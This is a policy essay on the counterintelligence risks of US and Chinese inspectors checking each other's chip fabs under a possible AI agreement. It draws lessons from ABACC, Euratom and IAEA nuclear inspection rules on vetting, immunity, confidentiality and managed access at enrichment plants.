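# Counterintelligence risk when rival nationals inspect each other's semiconductor fabs

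## What fab inspectors would check, and what a fab wants to hide

A fab is a factory that makes semiconductor chips on thin disks of silicon called wafers. Several proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) by international agreement depend on knowing how many AI chips exist and where they are, and one way to find out is to send inspectors into the fabs that make them. Under an agreement between the United States and China, some of those inspectors could be citizens of the rival country, with access to buildings that contain many trade secrets. This would create a counterintelligence risk, which is the chance that a foreign state uses the access to collect secrets, recruit staff or plant devices, weighted by the harm. There is precedent in two nuclear inspection systems, one set up by Argentina and Brazil and the other run by the European Commission, whose inspectors have worked in sensitive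 plants across national borders for decades.

No such AI agreement exists, but people inside the industry have begun to ask for the means to make one. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, set out a three-step slowdown that ends in coordination with authoritarian governments, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance." The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed on much less. At a September summit they settled on a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen in November, Presidents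 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, by the US Treasury Secretary's account (AsiaOne 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of these measures involves inspectors, and Trump warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has urged Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

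### Why inspect a fab

Companies build the strongest AI models by running thousands of expensive, specialized chips together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (elementary arithmetic operations) and require approval for runs above 10^22. Neither side could rely on these limits without knowing where the other's chips are, which is the case for counting them.

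Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think looking for large data centers is a weaker approach than tracking chips, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites and a covert data center may be hard to detect. The supply chain for AI chips, by contrast, is narrow. They suggest establishing where chips are at some starting point, either through declarations and physical inspections or by monitoring fabrication plants, and then keeping the chips under watch. The number of chips in monitored data centers should then equal the starting stock plus new production, minus any chips the owners have retired, so an error in the production figure carries forward into every later balance.

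Inspectors would check that a fab made as many AI chips as it declared. They would also look for undeclared production, whether on a hidden line or in unrecorded batches on a declared one, and count lithography scanners, the machines that limit how much a fab can make. Nobody would invite inspectors to a wholly secret fab, so finding one would depend on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and records of equipment sales.

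Devices built into the chips might one day do part of this work without visiting inspectors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives expert estimates for such hardware ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility." Physical inspections need no new technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report compares inspections of data centers to those under the START nuclear arms treaty. One reason to use rival rather than neutral inspectors is that a third party trusted by everyone is hard to find, as the UN board concedes. Scher and colleagues deliberately leave room for the United States and China each to verify compliance independently.

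### How a chip is made

What inspectors could check, and what they might see while checking it, depends on the work going on around them. In outline it goes like this:

1. A design company such as Nvidia draws the circuit, and a specialist shop writes each layer of it onto a plate, the photomask.
2. Machines in the fab lay a thin film of material on a wafer 300 millimeters across and coat it with photoresist, a chemical that changes under light.
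3. A lithography scanner projects the pattern on the mask onto the resist. Older scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose much shorter wavelength prints finer lines.
4. Other machines wash away part of the resist, etch the exposed pattern into the film and, for some layers, implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts.
5. The fab cleans, polishes and measures the wafer, then repeats the cycle for the next layer. A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over roughly three months.
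6. After electrical tests, a packaging plant, often on another site, cuts the wafer into chips and joins each AI chip to its memory.

The process recipe is the full set of machine settings, materials and ordered steps a fab uses to make a given chip. Two companies can buy the same scanner and get very different results, mostly because they differ in their recipes and in tacit knowledge, the know-how that engineers gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. Fabs usually measure success by yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

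EUV scanners are a natural object for inspection because each is about the size of a bus, costs well over $100 million and comes from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. Their speed also limits how much a fab can produce. Suppose, in round figures, that a scanner exposes 150 wafers an hour and that each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures. The scanner can then complete at most 7.5 wafers an hour, or about 65,700 a year if it never stops, so a fab with ten scanners can complete at most 657,000. If the fab declares 400,000, inspectors still have to work out whether the scanners were idle for the rest of the time. Counting scanners is also less informative in China, where the leading chipmaker, SMIC, has built its most advanced chips with DUV scanners. These also make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so a count does not show how much of each kind a fab can produce.

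### Whose secrets are in the building

Four companies matter most for leading-edge logic chips, the processors that do the computing. The "nanometer" labels in the table are the industry's names for successive generations and no longer match the size of any part of the chip.

| Company | Home | Main leading-edge fabs | Newest generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | Hsinchu, Tainan and Kaohsiung; Phoenix, Arizona | 2-nanometer, in Taiwan since late 2025; older generations in Arizona |
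| Samsung | South Korea | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek; a newer site at Taylor, Texas | 2-nanometer |
| Intel | United States | Oregon and Arizona; Ireland | 18A, roughly a 2-nanometer class |
| SMIC | China | Shanghai | 7-nanometer class and a denser successor, both without EUV |

TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN board, and most of its leading-edge capacity is in Taiwan. Under a bilateral agreement, Chinese inspectors could therefore enter every fab on US soil and still miss most of the chips that American companies use. Inspections in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, would raise a dispute unrelated to AI.

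Washington would also be giving inspectors access to other people's secrets. TSMC's Arizona fab uses a Taiwanese process, Dutch scanners, and Japanese and American equipment to make its customers' chips. Inspecting Samsung's Texas plant could likewise expose Korean know-how. The US government can consent to an inspection on its territory, but the companies and countries that would lose most from a leak may have had no part in the negotiation.

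On the Chinese side, SMIC has less manufacturing know-how that TSMC or Intel would want, though its engineers have learned to get more out of DUV scanners than many outsiders expected. Washington would most like to learn how far China has got. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said in November that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chips, AsiaOne reported. A few days inside SMIC's best fab would make it much easier to estimate how many years.

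### Three kinds of harm

Companies fear the theft of know-how most. An inspector who brings home part of a process recipe, or just knowledge of how a rival solved a problem, can save engineers months of failed trials. The theft of such secrets by a state or a company for commercial gain is usually called industrial espionage. The loss is hard to detect when it happens and impossible to reverse. Its size depends on the technological gap between the two sides and on whether the inspector understands what he sees.

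Leaks of military and political intelligence hurt the host state more than the company. A visitor might learn how many chips the country could make in a crisis, which of them go to weapons programs, or whether the fab runs foreign machines that export controls should have kept out. An inspector who returns every few months can also learn which engineer is in debt or has just missed a promotion, and pass the name to an intelligence service. An engineer recruited this way may have years of access to files and machines that no inspector would see, so a visit can lead to far more damage than the inspector's own observations could cause.

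An inspector with access to a fab could sabotage it without understanding its recipe. They could leave a device on a network, install malicious software or contaminate a chemical line, and fabs are fragile enough that even small disturbances can be expensive. In early 2019, TSMC had to scrap wafers after a supplier delivered a faulty batch of photoresist, and the company estimated the lost revenue at about $550 million. That was an accident, but sabotage might look much the same, and the two governments would then argue over whether an inspector was involved.

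Precautions against one of these harms may do nothing about another. A cover over a machine hides its settings, but the escort who stands beside it all day could still be recruited. Searching visitors for electronics makes it harder for them to plant a device but doesn't stop them from remembering what they see.

### Needed and collateral information

Anything an inspector learns beyond what the check requires is collateral information. If the job is to count scanners, the layout of the production line, the brand of chemical on a trolley and the name on an engineer's badge are all collateral. The standard way to allow the check while protecting this information is managed access, in which the host admits inspectors under conditions such as escorts, fixed routes, covered equipment and restricted instruments.

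Separating what inspectors need to check from what a fab wants to hide is hard because some information is both. Yield, the share of chips that work, is the clearest example. An AI chip of 800 square millimeters, near the largest that a scanner can print in one exposure, fits about 64 times on a 300-millimeter wafer. At a yield of 60 percent the wafer gives 38 working chips, and at 80 percent it gives 51. A fab that processed 10,000 wafers at the higher yield but declared the lower one would have about 128,000 undeclared working chips. Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of as few as 5,000 chips could join up for a forbidden training run, and the hidden surplus would supply 25 such groups.

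So inspectors who use wafer counts to check a fab's output also need to know its yield. But yield is among the figures chipmakers guard most closely, because it largely determines what each working chip costs to make. In the example, the cost falls by a quarter as yield rises from 60 to 80 percent. Covers and escorts do not solve this problem, because the inspectors need the secret figure itself. They could count finished chips instead, but they would then have to be sure that no working chips left the building by another route, for instance as declared scrap, and this may take them into more rooms.

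The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar "transparency-security tradeoff" for AI verification in general. It considers the tradeoff most acute where basic facts, such as location or computing capacity, could reveal strategically sensitive information. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal, but judge the agreement worth having because they think the alternative is a race that could end in human extinction. A government that rates this danger lower would want much tighter limits on leaks before it signed.

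### The nuclear systems

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem since the 1950s, especially at uranium enrichment plants, where the machines are commercial secrets and could also help a country build a bomb.

Argentina and Brazil created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991. Both had developed uranium enrichment in secret under military governments that distrusted one another, and neither had opened its whole program to international inspectors. To verify that both countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, ABACC has Argentines inspect Brazilian sites and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones.

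Euratom safeguards are older and larger. The 1957 treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community gives the European Commission its own inspectors, who check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material in EU member states from its declared use. The inspectors are EU officials drawn from the member states, and the sites they inspect include enrichment plants whose owners compete for the same customers.

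The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the global nuclear inspectorate, with staff from many countries, including some that are hostile to one another. Plants in Argentina, Brazil and the EU receive inspectors from both the IAEA and their regional body.

The first question for chips is whether the rules and habits of these systems have contained industrial espionage. A clean record is good evidence only if somebody had a reason to spy and a fair chance of being caught. The second question is whether the same methods would work for US and Chinese inspectors at leading-edge fabs. A nuclear inspector can weigh a cylinder of uranium and measure its enrichment without learning how the centrifuges work, but it is far from clear that an inspector could check a fab's output without learning how the fab makes its chips. The politics are also less favorable. Argentina and Brazil were winding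 down a rivalry when they created ABACC, and Euratom's members share a common market, whereas the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips in the same week that the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

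## How ABACC and Euratom choose and bind their inspectors

When Argentine and Brazilian officials began planning mutual nuclear inspections in 1990, they intended each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants, without a joint agency. An agreement between the United States and China could take the same form, with each government sending its own officials. In *ABACC*, a 1996 talk, Marco Marzo recalled that the technicians drafting the plan heard nothing about a new organization until late in 1990. At the time of the talk, Marzo was the Brazilian member of ABACC's two-person planning and evaluation office.

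ABACC, which the two governments created instead, has only a small permanent staff. Its inspectors work for national bodies and return to them after an inspection, whereas the European Commission hires Euratom's inspectors as career officials. This difference determines, among other things, who can punish an inspector for passing on what he has seen.

### An ABACC inspection, step by step

Each government proposes its own experts to ABACC's Commission, a four-member board on which each country has two seats. In 1996 both countries filled theirs with the head of the national nuclear authority and a foreign ministry official. The Commission approves a list of inspectors, and the Secretariat, the permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro, picks people from it for each inspection. NTI, a Washington organization that tracks weapons treaties, describes this as a list of "qualified" inspectors, which suggests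 that the Commission checks competence more than loyalty. But each country's two members see the name of every foreign expert who might enter its plants, and they can object before the list is final. Marzo mentions no formal right for either country to reject a name on its own.

ABACC's list of inspectors had about 70 names in 1996, roughly 35 each from Argentina and Brazil. According to ABACC, there were 98 inspectors and 75 facilities under safeguards by 2025, and 119 inspections that year. Ten new Argentine inspectors took the agency's general course in October 2026.

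None of these people is a permanent employee of ABACC. Their national employers keep paying their salaries, while ABACC pays their travel costs and a daily allowance that Marzo called very good. In 1995 inspectors spent 1,489 person-days working for ABACC, 683 of them inside facilities. For 70 people, that averages about 21 days each, including about ten in a plant. They spent the other eleven months in their ordinary jobs, in some cases at a plant of the same kind in their own country. An ABACC inspector may therefore be an engineer who can use what he learns, whereas a spy normally has to pass it to one.

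Before an inspection, the team goes to headquarters, where staff brief them on the facility and give them measuring equipment and metal seals. The seals show whether anyone has opened a container between visits. ABACC photographs a unique pattern inside each seal before use, and when an inspector brings the seal back, staff cut it open and compare the pattern with the photograph. At the plant, the operator always accompanies the inspectors, according to ABACC. The inspectors audit documents, count and identify items, measure nuclear material without damaging it, check cameras and seals, and take samples.

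After an inspection, the inspectors return to headquarters, hand back the equipment and any unused or removed seals, write their report and enter the results in ABACC's inspection database. The Secretariat evaluates the report and notifies the national authority of the country concerned. Because the agency supplies the instruments, inspectors have little reason to bring their own into a plant. This makes it harder to smuggle a device in or a recording out, although ABACC does not give that as the purpose. The procedure also keeps the written record in one place, but it does not limit what inspectors remember.

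ABACC had no laboratories of its own in 1996, so it sent samples from Brazilian plants to Argentine laboratories and samples from Argentine plants to Brazilian ones. A laboratory learns mainly how enriched and how pure the uranium is from a small sample. A similar exchange would alarm a chipmaker, because a rival's laboratory could take a finished chip apart layer by layer. Inspectors at a fab would have to analyze samples on the premises or do without them.

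IAEA staff usually attend as well, since the two agencies now inspect jointly. Coordination was poor at first. Marzo complained that it was expensive and unnecessary for five or six inspectors to crowd into a very small laboratory holding a few kilograms of material, perhaps natural uranium, as sometimes happened. Joint inspections might discourage spying because inspectors from the two agencies can watch each other, but they also give the host more visitors to vet and escort.

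### Why the nationalities cross

ABACC's general procedures, which both countries follow, require cross-national inspection. The agency says this is to keep the results impartial. An Argentine inspecting an Argentine plant might have friends there or want to spare his government embarrassment. A Brazilian has less reason to overlook a discrepancy and more reason to look for one, because a secret Argentine bomb would threaten his own country. Marzo observed that inspectors took pride in representing their country and felt a strong sense of responsibility.

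The rule therefore guards against collusion between an inspector and the plant he inspects. It does nothing to prevent espionage and probably increases the risk, since the inspectors come from the country with the most to gain from the plant's secrets. That may have been tolerable in 1991 because the two programs were small and had more research and development facilities than commercial plants, and a stolen design would not have captured a large export market.

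The way ABACC staffs its teams increases how much a spy could learn. Marzo said it tries to send two people, one an expert in safeguards and the other in the design or operation of that type of plant, such as someone who worked in fuel fabrication for a fuel fabrication plant. The safeguards expert concentrates on the books and measurements, while the plant expert examines the design more closely and is better able to notice an undeclared change to it. ABACC checks both the material and the design at every inspection. It wants inspectors to use their judgment rather than be what Marzo called "robot inspectors," who only fill out forms.

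At a fab, the equivalent team would be an auditor and a process engineer, and the engineer might well come from a competitor. His experience would help him judge whether a group of machines made sense for the declared output, or whether an extra etching tool pointed to an undeclared product. It would also help him work out how the host had solved a manufacturing problem. The two governments could agree to send only auditors, which would protect the process recipe better but make it easier to disguise a production line. They could also take their plant experts from universities or from equipment makers in other countries. These experts would have weaker ties to a direct competitor, but they might still have ties to their own governments.

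ABACC chose its teams differently at one especially sensitive site, Brazil's centrifuge enrichment plant on a naval base. Marzo said that for unannounced visits there, ABACC had so far sent one Argentine inspector from the list together with an Argentine officer of the Secretariat. Secretariat officers earned about twice the normal salary for a comparable post, partly to make them independent, and their careers, unlike those of occasional inspectors, depended on the agency. Because both visitors were still Argentine, the arrangement offered little protection against an Argentine intelligence operation, though it offered some against an inspector stealing secrets on their own initiative.

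Marzo also put some trust in the profession's small size as a safeguard against secret bomb work. The nuclear community in both countries was so small, he said, that its members knew almost everyone with know-how in enrichment or reprocessing, and nearly all of those people worked with ABACC as inspectors or advisers. A group of enrichment experts from both countries met about every six months to discuss how to inspect the plants. Such familiarity could also deter a thief, who would be stealing from people he met regularly. But an intelligence service would also have a short list of useful people, who already have a respectable reason to meet. Chipmaking employs far more engineers, many of whom change companies, so personal acquaintance would be a weaker deterrent there.

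### Secrecy and immunity under ABACC

The 1991 agreement between Argentina and Brazil deals with secrets in two places. Böhlke (2022) reprints it in Portuguese in *O Sistema de Salvaguardas da Agência Internacional de Energia Atômica*, a study of Brazil's nuclear submarine program. One of the two places is Article II, under which each country keeps its right to develop peaceful nuclear energy while preserving its industrial, technological and commercial secrets. This gives a host grounds for withholding information but places no duty on the inspector.

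Article XIV bars the Secretariat from disclosing confidential industrial or commercial information about a country's facilities without that country's express consent. It also requires commissioners, staff and inspectors to keep whatever they learn through their work confidential, even after they leave ABACC. Article XII makes inspectors answerable only to the Secretariat while they are on assignment. An Argentine engineer therefore takes no orders from his Argentine employer while on assignment, about three weeks a year, but he returns to that employer afterward.

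The weak point is punishment, which Article XIV leaves to national law. Each country sets the penalties for its own citizens, wherever they commit the offence. If a Brazilian inspector sold an Argentine plant's secrets for private gain, Brazil would have good reason to prosecute him, because the scandal could end Brazilian access to Argentina. But if Brazil's own intelligence service had asked for the secrets, the Brazilian government would be responsible for punishing a leak that benefited it.

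The host also cannot easily step in. According to Marzo, inspectors have privileges and immunities in both countries while they work for ABACC, though he did not describe how far these reach. The agreement that Brazil and ABACC signed in 1992, printed in Brazil's official gazette, the Diário Oficial, as *Decreto No 1.090, de 21 de março de 1994* (1994), gives more detail on the agency's own protection. It grants immunities to officials of the Secretariat, with fuller ones for foreigners than for Brazilians, and gives visiting specialists only the courtesies that Brazilian law allows. It does not specifically mention inspectors.

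Several clauses of ABACC's agreement with Brazil would matter in a spying case. Brazilian authorities may not search ABACC's premises, archives or correspondence unless the agency waives its immunity. ABACC may also use codes and send sealed pouches with the same protection as diplomatic bags. An investigator who suspected an Argentine inspector could not simply seize his report or open a pouch on its way to Buenos Aires. In return, ABACC must see that its officials respect Brazilian law and do not abuse their privileges. Brazil also keeps a general right to take "appropriate" measures, which the agreement does not define, to protect its interests.

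There is still a good argument for immunity. Without it, a host could arrest an inspector who had found something embarrassing and accuse him of espionage. The danger would be greater between the United States and China, which have each imprisoned citizens of the other for spying, than it was between Argentina and Brazil. Inspectors who feared prison might also avoid asking necessary questions. Immunity limited to official acts would in principle leave theft open to prosecution, but the two governments would then have to agree on whether a particular question or measurement was part of the job. They would be least likely to agree when one was already alleging espionage.

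The remaining remedies are exclusion and political action. The Commission controls the list of inspectors and can remove a name from it, and an inspector who was removed would lose standing in a small field. If there is a serious breach of the agreement, the injured country may suspend or end it, notifying the United Nations and the Organization of American States. Ordinary disagreements go through diplomatic channels, which at ABACC can be fast. Marzo described an inspection in which an operator refused to give information. The inspectors told headquarters, the Secretary faxed the four commissioners, and the matter went through the foreign minister to the president, who ordered the operator's superiors to provide the information. ABACC had it within a week. This dispute was about access rather than leaks, but a complaint about an inspector could follow the same route. It worked because a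 president was willing to overrule his own country's plant for the sake of the other country's confidence. Marzo said he did not know what would happen if relations between the two countries went bad.

### Euratom's career inspectors

Under Article 82 of the Euratom Treaty, the European Commission recruits Euratom's inspectors itself, so governments do not put forward lists of candidates. The EU's Staff Regulations require it to recruit for ability, efficiency and integrity from among nationals of all the member states, and forbid it to reserve posts for any one nationality. Euratom therefore has no German or French quota of inspectors comparable to ABACC's two national halves.

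The same regulations forbid officials to seek or accept instructions from any government. The rule alone gives little protection, since a recruited agent would break it, but the terms of employment give it some force. A Euratom inspector has a salary, a career and eventually a pension from the EU, and can lose them for misconduct. He does not return to a national laboratory or a competing plant after an inspection. If he leaves for industry, his duty not to disclose what he learned still applies, and for two years he must tell the Commission about any new job he intends to take.

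Under Article 81, the Commission must consult a country's government before an inspector's first assignment there, and that consultation covers all his later assignments in the same country. The Commission would presumably listen to a government with evidence against an inspector, but the treaty gives the government no veto. An inspector who presents a document proving his authority has access at all times to the places, data and people he needs for safeguards. The state may have representatives accompany him, provided they do not delay or obstruct his work. If an operator refuses entry, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days.

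The United States and China share no such court, and neither is likely to accept a foreign inspector it had no power to refuse. France and Germany can accept one because the inspectors work for an institution both countries belong to, and because the two countries share a court and many other ties.

Inspectors also need a security clearance. Before officials can see EU classified information, the security authority of their own country investigates their background, and the Commission grants access based on the result. A Dutch plant that admits an Italian inspector is therefore relying partly on Italian vetting. This makes sense between allies, since Italian investigators can check an Italian's debts, family and criminal record much more easily than Dutch ones could. But a clearance from Beijing would not reassure the operators of a fab in Arizona about a Chinese inspector. They might even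 trust him less because of it, since the ministry that cleared him could be knowingly sending a spy.

Unlike ABACC's rules, Articles 81 and 82 of the Euratom Treaty do not bar inspectors from working in their own country. Under them, a French inspector may check a French plant. Managers may avoid some pairings when they assign staff, but that would be at their discretion, and the published rules do not show that they do it regularly. Euratom relies on inspectors' employment by the Commission to keep them impartial, whereas ABACC relies on their nationality. Euratom's long experience is therefore evidence about how an international civil service works in friendly countries, and only indirectly about rivals inspecting each other.

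The Euratom treaty is stricter on secrecy than ABACC's agreement in that it lets a host demand a trial in the inspector's home country, which ABACC's Article XIV does not expressly provide for. Article 194 of the treaty requires officials, and anyone else whose duties bring them into contact with protected information, to keep it secret even after they leave. Each member state must treat a breach as an offence against its own security or its laws on professional secrets, and must prosecute someone within its jurisdiction if another member state or the Commission asks it to.

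This duty, however, covers information classified under the security system of a member state or an EU institution. Centrifuge designs qualify because they could help somebody build a bomb. An etching machine's settings or a production line's yield would normally be trade secrets that no government has classified. A fab agreement that borrowed Article 194 would need to extend it to commercial information, or the host government would have to classify large parts of a private factory.

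Euratom relies on weaker rules for unclassified business information. The Staff Regulations forbid unauthorized disclosure of anything an official learns at work, with penalties ranging from a written warning to dismissal and a reduced pension. The Commission's current safeguards rules, Regulation 2025/974, include an article on the confidentiality of information it collects. An EU regulation cannot create a crime by itself, so prosecution again depends on national law.

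Euratom inspectors have immunity too. As EU officials, they cannot face legal proceedings for acts performed in their official capacity, even after they leave office. The immunity exists for the benefit of the institution, which must waive it whenever that would not harm the EU's interests. The Commission would have good reason to waive it for an inspector caught selling centrifuge drawings, since Euratom could hardly function if operators thought it protected thieves. It helps here that the inspectors' employer has no plants of its own to advance, because a national body might want the drawings.

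### What the IAEA adds

The Quadripartite Agreement sets separate rules for the IAEA's inspectors in Argentina and Brazil. The two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed it in December 1991, and it took effect in March 1994. The text, available as the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), is much more detailed about secrecy than the agreement that created ABACC, but its clauses on designation and confidentiality apply to the IAEA's inspectors, not ABACC's.

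Brazil and Argentina can refuse any inspector the IAEA proposes, and the agreement does not require them to give reasons. The IAEA's Director General proposes each inspector in writing, giving the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The two countries then have thirty days to say, through ABACC, whether they accept, and no one may inspect there until they do. They can also object to an inspector at any time afterwards, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which is made up of member states.

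The right to refuse inspectors without giving reasons suits a counterintelligence service, which may suspect someone on evidence it cannot reveal. It also suits a government that wants to keep out an inspector for being too good at the job, as some hostile states have tried to do elsewhere. A fab agreement would have to allow refusals without letting them stop inspections. Each side could nominate many more inspectors than it needs and let the other reject a fixed share. With three nominees for each post, for example, a host could reject half without explanation and still leave more than enough to fill every post.

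The agreement also limits the IAEA to requiring the minimum information it needs to do its work, including information about facilities. During routine inspections, its staff may access only the accounting records and those "strategic points" that the parties have specified beforehand. They may not operate the plant or direct its employees. If they want to see a particular operation, they must ask the operator to carry it out. The agreement caps inspection effort as well; for a reactor, the limit is one sixth of a person-year annually.

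In a fab, the strategic points might be the place where blank wafers enter, the bays that hold the scanners and the dock where finished wafers leave. Agreeing on them in advance would let the host cover or move sensitive equipment once, rather than before each visit. But the host would also know which areas the inspectors would not check. To deal with this problem, the nuclear agreement provides for special inspections beyond the routine ones, after consultation and with the host's consent to any additional access.

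Article 7 may contain the rule that transfers best to chip fabs. Inspectors need to know how a plant is laid out, but if a country regards some design information as particularly sensitive, IAEA staff must be prepared to examine it on that country's premises or at ABACC. No copy has to go to Vienna, provided the documents remain available for further examination. This protects against a break-in at headquarters or a clerk with access to the files, which a promise of confidentiality cannot do. A chipmaker could similarly keep a floor plan or a record of wafer starts (the number of wafers that enter production) in a reading room at the fab. An inspector could still memorize a few figures, which would be enough to reveal a secret as compact as yield.

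The IAEA may not communicate anything it learns to any state, organization or person, except for specific information to the Board and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties. Its statute, which Böhlke also reprints, forbids staff to reveal manufacturing secrets or take instructions from outside the agency. Government representatives and ABACC's inspectors may accompany the IAEA's inspectors, as long as they do not delay them.

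IAEA inspectors have immunity for official acts, which the Director General can waive. If an inspector leaked information, the host could have his designation withdrawn at once and the agency could dismiss him. But criminal punishment would again require cooperation from others, above all from the country he was in by then.

### The rules side by side

| | ABACC | Euratom | IAEA in Argentina and Brazil |
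|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the inspector? | A national body in his own country; ABACC pays travel and a daily allowance | The European Commission | The IAEA |
| Who may refuse him? | The Commission, half of whose members the host appoints | The Commission decides after consulting the host, which has no veto | The host, within thirty days or at any later time |
| Who vets him? | His government chooses whom to propose; the Commission approves the list | The security authority of his own country, for clearance; the European Commission, for recruitment | The IAEA when it hires him; the host when it considers his designation |
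| Who escorts him? | The operator, always | State representatives, if the host asks for this | ABACC inspectors and state representatives, if they choose |
| What sanction follows a leak? | Penalties under his own country's law; the Commission can drop him from the list | Discipline up to dismissal and a reduced pension; prosecution by a member state if the secret was classified, after any waiver of immunity | Withdrawal of designation and dismissal; prosecution if the Director General waives immunity |

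## Enrichment plants: inspection with the machines covered

Confidentiality rules allow an inspector to be punished for passing on a secret, but they cannot stop him from seeing it. Uranium enrichment plants are the nuclear sites most like a fab, because their machines are hard to design and worth copying. In addition to using confidentiality rules, the governments that own these plants have limited where inspectors go, how often they enter and which parts of the machines they can see.

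### What a centrifuge plant does

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb typically needs 90 percent or more. A centrifuge plant raises the share by spinning a gas, uranium hexafluoride, in tall cylinders called rotors. The heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so the plant pipes many of them together into a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next. Natural uranium enters the cascade as feed and leaves as two streams, the enriched product and a depleted remainder called tails. Feed, product and tails all travel in steel cylinders that an inspector can weigh and sample.

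The secret of a centrifuge is how to keep its rotor spinning at very high speed for years without wobbling or bursting. A better bearing or a stronger rotor makes enrichment cheaper. Most of this is invisible from outside because a casing encloses the moving parts, and inspectors don't need to look inside it. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), a guide from two US national laboratories, states in capital letters that the IAEA does not need to verify the inner details of rotors, bearings, scoops and housings.

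Inspectors need some access to the machine hall because centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Reactor fuel has already received more than half of the enrichment work needed for a weapon. An operator could do the rest by connecting cascades in series or sending the product through them again. Weighing cylinders at the door might not reveal this, but inspectors inside the hall might notice a changed pipe.

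### The Hexapartite compromise

In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology joined the IAEA and Euratom in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to decide how much access inspectors should have. The six were Australia, Japan, the United States and the three home countries of the enrichment company Urenco: Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. They needed an effective inspection method that would not reveal their centrifuge designs.

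In a US contribution, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) studied a plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio. They considered 290 combinations of instrument, location and purpose, judged 84 of them practicable, and reduced these to ten strategies. In the most open strategy, inspectors would carry radiation detectors through the machine hall at intervals of a week to a month. Other strategies would put the detectors on the overhead crane, on the roof or behind ports in the wall. In one, plant employees would carry sealed instruments through the hall while the inspector waited outside.

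Gordon and colleagues wrote that frequent access to the floor of the machine hall would provide most of the relevant information but could also expose the most technology. They rejected having an employee walk around with a video camera, since the operator could misrepresent where the camera was. The same objection applies to any proposal to inspect a fab by video while the host holds the camera. Fixed cameras were more promising, because the inspectorate would know where they were and what they could see.

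Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, reported that after two and a half years the project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors would enter the machine halls only a few times a year, without advance notice, and do the rest of their work outside the halls. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, a 1987 conference paper, the approach was to apply equally to every country with the technology, so no company would have to reveal more than its competitors did.

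Durst and colleagues found that by 2009 such visits usually numbered 4 to 14 a year. The inspector normally asks for entry within two hours. Once inside, he looks for feed or withdrawal equipment that the operator has not declared, follows the pipes and compares them with reference photographs. He may also measure the gas in a pipe with a radiation detector, or wipe a surface to pick up traces of highly enriched uranium. The photographs would be useful to a spy, so they stay at the plant in a locked enclosure. The national authority and the IAEA have both sealed it, so neither can open it without the other finding out.

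Surprise visits make up for some of the missing access. The IAEA aims to detect within a month the production of enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If visits fell at random through the year, a plant with 14 of them would have about a 70 percent chance of at least one in any given 30 days, compared with 29 percent for a plant with four. Some countries refuse visits at night, on weekends or on holidays, which would give a cheating operator time to work undisturbed.

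The two-hour wait gives the host time to protect secrets but not to hide most violations. Staff can switch off displays, lock up drawings and pull a curtain across a doorway. They would struggle to drain a cascade, restore its declared piping and remove the enriched gas. A fab could hide more in the same two hours, because its automated carriers can take a batch of undeclared wafers out of a room in minutes.

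One of the project's best recommendations was a "go/no-go" test for checks inside the hall, which tells the inspector only whether the gas is below 20 percent uranium-235. It doesn't reveal the exact enrichment at that point in the cascade, since that might help a competitor reconstruct how the plant works. Newer instruments can record sensitive details. The IAEA has used a laser scanner to check whether a plant's layout has changed, and Durst and colleagues warned that its images capture intricate design details. The host then has to worry about who keeps the data as well as what the inspector remembers.

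The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) recommends sorting what happens in the machine hall into work inspectors do themselves, work they may watch and things the operator should conceal. Operators can then lay out inspection routes that show the necessary piping but not the proprietary equipment. Covers are a fallback for cases where keeping inspectors out of an area does not solve the problem. This is much easier in a new building, but the fabs that matter most for AI are already running, and the guide warns that giving inspectors access while protecting secrets can be difficult and expensive to arrange after a plant is built.

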